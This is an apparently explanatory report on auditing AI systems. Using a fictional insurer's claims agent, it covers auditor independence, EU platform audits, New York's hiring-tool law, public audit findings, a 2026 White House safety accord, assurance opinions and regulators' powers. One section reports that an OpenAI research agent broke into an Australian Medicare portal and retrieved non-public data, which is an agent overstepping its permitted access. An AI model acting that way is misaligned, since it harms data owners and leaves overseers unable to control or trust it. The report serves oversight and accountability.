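Contractual rights only partly solve the problem. A small insurer may have too little bargaining power to get them, and even an insurer with a right to be told about changes can't be sure that the supplier reported every one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the insurer's supplier refuses, the examiner should at least limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports and name the missing evidence in the report.

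The insurer can run some checks without the supplier's help by rerunning old claims every week, as it would after an announced update. It should mix the old claims with new ones and regularly replace some of them to make the test harder for the supplier to recognise.

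## Who audits, who pays, and what required audits have found

An examiner with full access to the claims agent may still go easy on the insurer, because the insurer usually chooses and pays the examiner.

### Threats to an examiner's independence

Suppose the fictional insurer pays an accounting firm £300,000 a year to examine the agent, and £2.4 million for tax advice and IT consulting. The firm could lose both contracts if it gives the agent an unfavourable report. Accountants call this a self-interest threat. Even without the other work, the firm would want the insurer to hire it again next year.

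If the firm had designed the agent's payment controls, it would be reluctant to report that they don't work, which is a self-review threat. A partner who has dealt with the same managers for ten years may stop checking what they say, which is a familiarity threat. Either threat may lead even an honest examiner to accept a plausible explanation a little too early.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how large the effect can be. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants over two years and published the results in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

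For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The new arrangements made auditors much more truthful, but the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging insurance claims, so the result may not carry over to them.

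### What financial audit changed after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the audit of listed companies in four ways that matter here:

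- **Oversight.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. The profession had previously done most of this itself.
- **Banned services.** Auditors may not sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial IT systems.
- **Rotation.** The lead partner and the reviewing partner must step down after five years.
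- **Appointment.** Independent directors on the audit committee, rather than the executives, hire and oversee the auditor.

In 2014 the EU went further, generally requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. It also capped permitted non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee. A similar cap would limit the claims agent's examiner to £210,000 of other work, instead of £2.4 million.

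The company still pays its auditor under all these rules, and the American board's inspectors still find weak audits. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. There is no comparable figure for audits of AI systems, because no equivalent body routinely reviews the auditors' files.

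The insurer could adopt most of the post-Enron rules without waiting for a law. Its audit committee could appoint the examiner, refuse to buy other services from the same firm, and change the lead examiner every five years.

### Competence and liability

An independent examiner also needs to be competent. Examining the claims agent takes claims specialists, statisticians, and engineers who can test permissions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, but the argument matches what examining the claims agent would require.

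Liability gives examiners a further reason to be careful, but a weaker one than many readers would expect. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors generally owe no duty of care to outsiders who rely on the accounts to buy shares. By similar reasoning, a claimant whom the agent wrongly refused could probably not sue the examiner who had given the agent a clean report, and would have to pursue the insurer instead.

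The insurer could sue the examiner, but their contract may cap the damages, so the board should at least know what the cap is. Suppose it is three times the £300,000 fee, and the examiner carelessly misses the water-damage fault. If the 12,000 refused claims average £800, the insurer owes its customers £9.6 million and can recover at most £900,000. Without a cap, only the largest firms might be willing to do the work, and they might qualify their reports more heavily.

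### Private firms, accredited bodies and public auditors

A government could audit AI systems itself, or leave the work to private firms and supervise them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine auditing regimes divide this work in high-risk fields such as aviation, nuclear power, telecommunications, finance and medical software. It splits each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and records who does each part.

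Public bodies did more where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and the claims were costly to verify. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices such as phones, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks those bodies. Private auditors also do most of the work on company accounts, partly because there are too many companies for a government to audit.

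| Auditor | Who chooses and pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private firm | The company | Can expand and hire specialists quickly | Has a reason to be lenient |
| Accredited body | Usually the company, from an approved list | An outsider has checked its competence | Still depends on the company's fees |
| Private firm appointed by a public body | The public body, perhaps using an industry levy | Has less reason to please the company | Slow, inflexible tendering |
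| Public auditor | The state | Can have legal powers and security clearance | Struggles to expand or match private pay |

Accreditation, including accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006, therefore addresses competence better than it addresses fees.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the most sensitive tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, security and simpler model tests under public supervision. A public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their study describes how existing regimes work but does not measure which ones catch the most problems, so it is better evidence of what governments find practical than of what is effective.

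By this reasoning, private firms could audit the insurer's claims agent, because many insurers may use such agents and people already understand most of the harms. The case for a public auditor is stronger for the company that supplies the agent's model. Stein and colleagues also suggest choosing an auditor for each job from a pool of private firms, based on expertise. If the regulator made the choice, the insurer could pay for the audit without picking its own auditor, which is close to what worked in Gujarat.

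Public ownership does not guarantee independence. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* objects that the center describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The center charges developers no audit fee, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with them if they can withdraw their cooperation.

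### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest test so far of compulsory audits that cover algorithms. Article 37 requires a yearly audit of every platform and search engine the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check whether each service meets its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising, recommendations and risks to society.

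The platform commissions and pays for the audit (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). Article 37 is meant to limit the resulting pressure on the auditor. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the same organisation may not do the platform's audits for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it. But this ban does not cover unrelated services, so an audit firm can still have a lot of other business with the platform to lose.

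#### Who did the audits

Large accounting firms did most of the audits in the first round. EY audited five of the eight social media platforms (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X chose the consultancy FTI Consulting. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that Wikipedia used a smaller firm, Holistic AI, and that many of the big firms already had relationships with the platforms they audited. EY, for example, was also the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

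#### What they concluded

The law requires reasonable assurance, and Deloitte noted that the Commission kept this requirement in its final audit rules. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
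| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The 84% is 16 of the 19 platforms. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who also work for KPMG, had earlier counted negative reports for 18. The difference may come from reports that contained negative findings but no overall opinion. KPMG carries out these audits, so it has an interest in how they look, but the reports are public and others can check its counts.

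So many negative opinions are less alarming here than they would be in financial audit, because a platform has dozens of obligations and failing one usually makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would pass all of them only about 5% of the time. An overall opinion that is negative for nearly every platform gives readers little information, and the conclusions on individual obligations are much more useful.

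In the second round, for example, 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on the platform's duty to promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. The claims agent's refusal letters serve the same purpose as these notices.

Negative findings fell from 11% to 6%, which is encouraging, but the percentages appear to leave out obligations on which the auditors reached no conclusion. Facebook, Instagram and the clothing retailer Zalando had the largest shares of these. Zalando's auditors lacked enough evidence for some conclusions. They also never considered the company's controls reliable enough to support an opinion, so they had to test outcomes as well. Only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat received a positive overall opinion, with or without comments.

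#### Inconsistent and withheld opinions

Auditors responded differently to open Commission investigations. In the second round, X's auditor made no negative finding on any individual obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. KPMG reports that Facebook and Instagram's auditors gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

Wikipedia went from being the only platform with no negative findings to having the highest share of them. This may be partly due to how the findings were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

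DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem when it compared how auditors of eight platforms had tested a single rule, which lets influencers declare advertising. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors had interpreted the rule differently and some had tested it much more rigorously than others. The observatory also notes that most of the audit firms came from financial and sustainability assurance, which may not prepare them to judge how a platform operates.

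The most serious criticism of the audits concerns how they handle risks to society, such as harm to children or elections. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that auditors in the first round checked whether platforms had a documented process for assessing these risks and had linked each risk to a response. Only X received any negative opinions on these duties. Auditors declined to give an opinion in four cases, all involving companies the Commission was already investigating over the same duties.

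During an investigation, an auditor would do better to report what the tests found and state that the Commission has yet to decide than to withhold an opinion. The auditor may not want to prejudge the investigation, but it still has its own evidence, and without its opinion the public has none where one would be most useful.

#### What the Commission did

The Commission has made its own inquiries as well as using the audits. According to KPMG, by the second round of audits it had sent 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three of the investigations, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine.

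The Commission imposed that fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025 for misleading blue verification ticks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers who wanted data. X's second audit, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, had contained no negative finding on any obligation. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the Commission opened its case in 2023 and looked partly at conduct from before the audit period. Still, someone who read only the audit's findings on individual obligations would not have expected a fine.

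The audits have made much more information public. The published version of EY's first YouTube audit includes the contract between the two companies and EY's assessment of inherent, control and detection risk. Readers can therefore see what YouTube asked EY to do and why EY tested some areas more than others, which is more than most private examinations of AI systems disclose.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

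Unlike Europe's platforms, which know that they need an audit, employers in New York City largely decide for themselves whether the city's audit law, Local Law 144, applies to them. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

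The central measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

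In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found published audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers with no published audit have not necessarily broken the law. They may not use such a tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the law. The city's rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or carry more weight than anything else in the decision. An employer whose recruiters nominally make the final choice can conclude that it needs no audit, even if those recruiters nearly always follow the tool. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

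The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of them.

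Complaints were unlikely to work well here because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them. To enforce such a law, a regulator would have to require every large employer to declare which tools it uses, then check a random sample of those that declare none.

### What public auditors have found in government

Most countries have a national audit office that examines government spending and reports to parliament. The departments it audits do not choose it or pay it a fee that it could lose, so it avoids the main threat to independence in the DSA audits.

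In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms that Dutch government bodies were using. Its criteria, published the year before, covered governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT security, with ethical questions throughout. Three of the algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had failings that ranged from poor control over how an algorithm performed to possible bias and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes such as burglary are likely.

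The court chose the nine itself, so two-thirds is not an estimate of the failure rate across the Dutch government. In 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and had entered only 5% of them in the public register of algorithms.

Other audit offices have found similar gaps. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that the country's tax office had only partly effective arrangements for governing its AI. The tax office had 43 AI models in use in May 2024, and 74% of its models lacked a completed data ethics assessment, which its own policy required.

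In 2023 the UK's National Audit Office examined a machine-learning system that flagged possible fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. It found that the Department for Work and Pensions had limited ability to test whether the system treated some groups unfairly, partly because many claimants had not answered optional questions about their background. The insurer may have the same difficulty testing whether its system treats disabled people unfairly.

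These auditors named systems and published unfavourable findings, which private auditors often cannot do without their client's consent. But these audits mostly covered governance, documents and controls. The auditors did not reassess a large sample of individual cases, so the results cannot show how many people received a wrong decision. National audit offices also generally lack the power to examine a private insurer.

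### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for the most advanced models:

1. Controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
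2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The structure resembles the one large companies use for financial reporting, with internal audit in the second layer and the audit committee in the fourth. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

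The original accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to check how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
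| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last promise is less firm than the others. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

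#### Who counts as an auditor

Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, and agree on a scope that left out the largest risks. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor also calls for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do the job badly.

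Both objections come from people whose firms sell assurance, and rules on qualifications could bring such firms more work and keep out their rivals. The evidence from Enron and Gujarat supports the objections, but the firms' commercial interest affects which rules would be best. Requiring an accounting licence or formal accreditation might exclude research groups such as METR, which helped find the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of fees and publication of each audit's scope would address most of Desai's concerns without reserving the work for one profession.

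#### The case for starting voluntarily

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The vice president presented the approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

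There are good arguments for starting with a voluntary scheme. Congress is deadlocked on AI legislation, so the alternative for now may be no federal requirement. A voluntary scheme is also faster. The companies promised to hire auditors about three months after signing, whereas the first DSA audit reports appeared two years after the EU adopted the law. Nobody has yet settled criteria for auditing frontier models, so a detailed law passed this year might require the wrong tests. New York's experience also shows that passing a law achieves little if nobody enforces it.

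The main argument against voluntary audits is that a company can narrow its auditor's scope, or drop the auditor, when the findings start to cost it money, which is also when an audit would be most valuable. Duball reports that the accord had no enforcement mechanism, and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. A voluntary start is worth having if the companies publish who their auditors are and what the auditors tested and found, because lawmakers could then build on the results. Outsiders will learn very little if the reports go only to the companies' own boards.

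Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for its controls, so some auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should test against. A company might ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be reviewing its own work. Even if everything goes to plan, an auditor who wants to see controls operate under the new standards for six months could not finish before the end of July 2027.

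## What boards and regulators should receive

An auditor's findings are useful only if they reach people who can act on them. The directors who gave the claims agent its authority mostly see managers' summaries of its decisions.

### From the log to the boardroom

Suppose the agent makes 34,000 decisions in January, including 14 wrongful refusals of emergency heating repairs. The log contains all 14, but nobody reads all 34,000 entries. The dashboard shows the weekly refusal rate, and 14 cases are too few to change it noticeably. The monthly management report shows excellent results for the appeals team, because it reversed all 14 refusals within its two-day target. The paper for the board's risk committee shows appeals as one green square among twenty.

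Every figure is accurate, but the directors still don't know that frail people spent two days without heating, because the dashboard shows rates instead of harm and the later reports left the harm out too.

The committee can reduce this filtering with little effort by fixing its measures a year ahead, so that managers can't drop one when its results get worse. It can also ask for ten complete case files with each paper, five drawn at random and five that someone outside management considers the most worrying. Ten files are too few to establish an error rate, but the worrying ones would probably have included a heating claim.

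### Three lines, and why the third reports to the board

That person outside management would usually be the head of internal audit. Many organisations divide the work of managing and checking risk using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). At the insurer, the first line is the claims department and the engineers who run the agent. They own the risk and operate the controls. The second line, the risk and compliance teams, advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both. An external examiner is outside all three.

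The IIA considers the second line part of management and therefore never fully independent, even if it reports directly to the board. The insurer's head of risk may have doubts about the agent but may also have helped approve it.

Internal audit reports to the board so that the people it examines can't control it. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, meets them without managers present, and approves the audit plan and its budget. If the head of claims set the budget, they might cut it the year after an unwelcome finding about the agent. Internal auditors must also stay out of management's decisions so that they never review their own work.

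The IIA published a new version of its Three Lines Model in July 2026, with boards as the main audience (The IIA, *Statements of Position*). The new version keeps the three lines and covers coordination between them in more detail (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). Coordination is often poor. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software. In that survey, 60% of organisations had not started to integrate the work of these functions or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature arrangement. Without coordination, a board could receive three reports on the agent, each with a different definition of an error.

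Automation can also make the first and second lines harder to distinguish. ICAEW's *Unpicking the three lines* says that second-line compliance checks are now often automated and run alongside the first line. If the compliance team screens refusals with a copy of the agent's own model, its check is barely separate from the first line.

### Setting up internal audit for AI

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that existing assurance at companies developing the most advanced models went beyond particular models and security certificates to how the companies govern themselves. Much of their advice on internal audit would also suit companies that only use AI.

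Auditing the model gives the most direct view of what it can do, but the results go out of date fastest and the work requires scarce specialists. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors have most of the necessary skills. Governance costs the least to audit, but well-documented governance can hide technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, when attackers exploited a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

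In-house auditors know the company and can see secret material without the company having to share it outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it has to receive sensitive data and may also sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists. The arrangement can change over time, as it did at Monzo, a British bank that outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

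Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit could be three releases out of date. They suggest adding rapid reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after unexpected events, and automated checks that run continuously, although someone would then have to audit those checks too.

Internal auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs, as well as written policies, to test whether controls work in practice. Where a company can't safely give technical access, Gomez and colleagues recommend offering only limited assurance. An external examiner would have to agree to limited assurance at the start, because ISAE 3000 doesn't allow a later switch to it for lack of evidence.

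The paper's argument is based on other industries, and it doesn't measure whether internal audit has made any AI developer safer. Internal audit also reports to the board, however it is designed, so outsiders may never find out if the directors ignore its reports.

### The four forms of opinion

Outsiders are more likely to see an external examiner's report. A financial auditor who finds nothing materially wrong gives an unqualified opinion, also called an unmodified or clean one. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from the Irish audit regulator, sets out the other three forms:

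| | Material, but confined | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor found that the accounts are wrong | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A problem is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular parts of the accounts, affects a substantial proportion of them, or concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts as a whole. A qualified opinion is clean "except for" the problem it describes. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are wrong. A disclaimer means that the auditor gives no opinion, so it isn't a milder form of adverse opinion.

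If managers restrict the auditor's work and this leaves a gap in the evidence, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor must tell the board.

The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) uses the same forms for other subjects. The report must also state the level of assurance and any significant limitations, and keep recommendations separate from the conclusion.

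### A report on the claims agent

A short report on management's four statements might read as follows. The results are invented so that each form appears once.

> **Independent assurance report to the board.** We examined management's four statements about the claims agent for 1 January to 31 December 2026, using criteria that the board approved and that may not suit other purposes. Versions 7.1 to 7.4 ran during the year, and version 7.4 has run since 2 November. We carried out reasonable assurance work on authorisation, control and effectiveness. We give a qualified conclusion on **authorisation**. In our opinion, management's statement is fairly stated in all material respects, except that the agent decided 2,400 travel claims and one claim for a garden shed without a mandate. We give an adverse conclusion on **control**. In our opinion, management's statement is not fairly stated, because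 staff could not halt queued payments from 9 June until the end of the year. We give an unqualified conclusion on **effectiveness**. In our opinion, management's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. Specialists decided 473 randomly chosen claims afresh and found one error, a payment that the policy did not cover. They found no errors in a separate sample of 598 valid claims from people aged 75 or over. We planned to give limited assurance on **safety**, but we disclaim a conclusion because the supplier did not let us test the deployed model and the insurer does not record what happens to people after it refuses an urgent claim. We did not test version 7.4 separately, claims in languages other than English, or any change made after 31 December. Our conclusions do not cover decisions in 2027.

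The travel claims make up 0.6% of the year's decisions and all come from one queue, so a qualification is enough. The emergency stop was faulty for 206 days, more than half the year, and it is central to management's claims about control.

The last paragraph matters most to a board deciding whether to keep the agent. Only about 78 of the 473 sampled decisions would have come from version 7.4, the one still running. Even if all 78 were right, that version's error rate could be nearly 4%.

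#### Why there is no overall score

Suppose the board asks for a single figure, and someone awards three points for an unqualified conclusion, two for a qualified one, one for a disclaimer and none for an adverse one. The agent scores 6 out of 12. Next year the engineers repair the emergency stop, but the agent starts refusing valid claims, so the control and effectiveness conclusions swap places. The score is still 6, although the directors now have a different problem.

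The point for the disclaimer is also arbitrary, because the examiner doesn't know whether the agent is safe.

A single overall opinion would be little better. In a financial audit, IAASA doesn't let an auditor give an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole and a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. If the claims examiner followed that rule and gave an adverse overall opinion because of the emergency stop, the report couldn't include the clean conclusion on effectiveness. Separate conclusions also show who has to act, since engineers can repair the stop but only the board can authorise travel claims.

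### When to stop relying on the report

Some events should make the board stop relying on part of the report until revalidation, meaning a fresh independent conclusion on the changed system.

| Event | Example | Conclusions to suspend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the agent's model | Effective, safe |
| New tool | Engineers let the agent browse the web | Authorised, controlled, safe |
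| Wider permissions | The payment limit rises to £5,000 | All four |
| New population | The insurer buys a rival and sends its customers' claims to the agent | Authorised, effective, safe |
| Serious incident | A claimant goes to hospital after a refusal | Safe, and any other that the cause calls into question |

Erpenbach also lists a change of provider and new connections to other software as events that may reopen an approval.

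Someone at the insurer has to notice the event, because under ISAE 3000 the examiner has no duty to keep testing after signing the report. The safest arrangement is for the software that releases changes to notify internal audit automatically, so that a manager who wants the new version live quickly doesn't decide whether the change is important enough to report.

If the insurer changed the agent 12 times a year and each revalidation took six weeks, the reviews would take 72 weeks a year. The board therefore has to scale each review to the size of the change. After a small rewording of the instructions, engineers could rerun a fixed set of old claims the same day, with internal audit checking the results. A new model would need a new sample, and while the examiner reviews it, the insurer could cut the agent's limit to £200 and have people approve its refusals.

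### What regulators can find out for themselves

Regulators can inspect a company, question its staff and demand its records, so they don't have to rely on what its board receives or chooses to pass on. DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025), from a forum of four UK regulators, explains that the competition authority can request a company's data and code. The data protection regulator audits organisations and has asked some under investigation to commission an independent audit. An inspector who wants to know about the heating claims should ask for the log, because they won't be in the committee paper.

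Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets UK financial regulators require a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person. According to *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, used this power 31 times that year. Seven of the reviews were in insurance, and only one of the 31 was mainly about technology. The FCA sets the scope of every review, and the firm pays for it.

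The firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of the 31 cases. The FCA has to approve the choice, which removes some of the pressure on the reviewer to be lenient, but the reviewer may still hope for more work from the firm. If an agent has harmed customers, the FCA would do better to appoint the reviewer itself.

The 19 reviews completed that year cost £2.5 million each on average. Insurance reviews were much cheaper, with three costing about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026).

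Employees often know about a fault long before a regulator does. UK law protects workers from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing to their employer or to an official body such as the FCA. An engineer at the insurer who knew that the emergency stop was broken, and whose manager wouldn't report it, could go to the FCA under this protection. In the year to March 2026, whistleblowers' information led to 523 instances of direct action, including a section 166 review, according to FCA figures reprinted by the NPA.

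#### Comparing firms that share a supplier

Regulators can also see patterns that no single firm can. Suppose ten insurers use the same model to decide 1,000 water-damage claims each per week, and each normally refuses 20%. After an update, the refusal rate rises to 22% at all ten. At one insurer, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so its managers could reasonably attribute a two-point rise to chance. For the ten combined, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the same rise is five standard errors and would almost never occur by chance.

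A cold winter could also raise refusals at every insurer, so the regulator should compare these insurers with others that use a different model. To do any of this, it needs to know which supplier and model version each firm uses, and the firms have to count refusals the same way. The regulator's usual powers may not cover the model's supplier, but the UK Treasury can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, which lets regulators demand information from them directly.

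### The Medicare portal breach

A regulator also needs firms to report serious incidents promptly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

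| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

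OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A first report needs to include only what happened, when, and whom to call. European data protection law already requires organisations to report certain personal data breaches within 72 hours where feasible, and allows them to send the details later.

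A reporting deadline would have addressed only the second delay. The first delay was a monitoring failure, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. The third delay happened inside the government, which needed a staffed contact point and a rule about whom to tell next.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory incident reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out, although the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents it as settled. The government's wider proposals would require developers to report incidents and have third parties evaluate their models, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator,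 frontier model security obligations*. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't see what it concluded about its own nine days.

### Directors' duty to monitor

Directors can be personally liable if they make no attempt to find out what their company is doing. The best-known rule comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors. In 1996 a Delaware court approved a settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system.

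The state's Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Stone v Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders seldom win because they have to prove bad faith, and carelessness is not enough.

In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued after three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company. They alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, and that managers had received warnings of contamination that never reached the directors. The court allowed the claim to proceed past the first stage because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

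By the same reasoning, the board of an American insurer that let an agent decide most of its claims would be unwise not to get regular reports on the agent. An independent committee, such as the ones the White House accord's signatories aim to convene by 31 January 2027, would help to show that the board had tried to oversee the agent. But Caremark claims mainly concern breaches of the law, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to extend them to ordinary business risks. A lawful but expensive mistake by the agent probably wouldn't be enough to support such a claim.

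The fictional insurer is British, so Caremark doesn't apply to it. Its directors owe a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence under the Companies Act 2006. In a case about the collapse of Barings Bank, an English court held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it.

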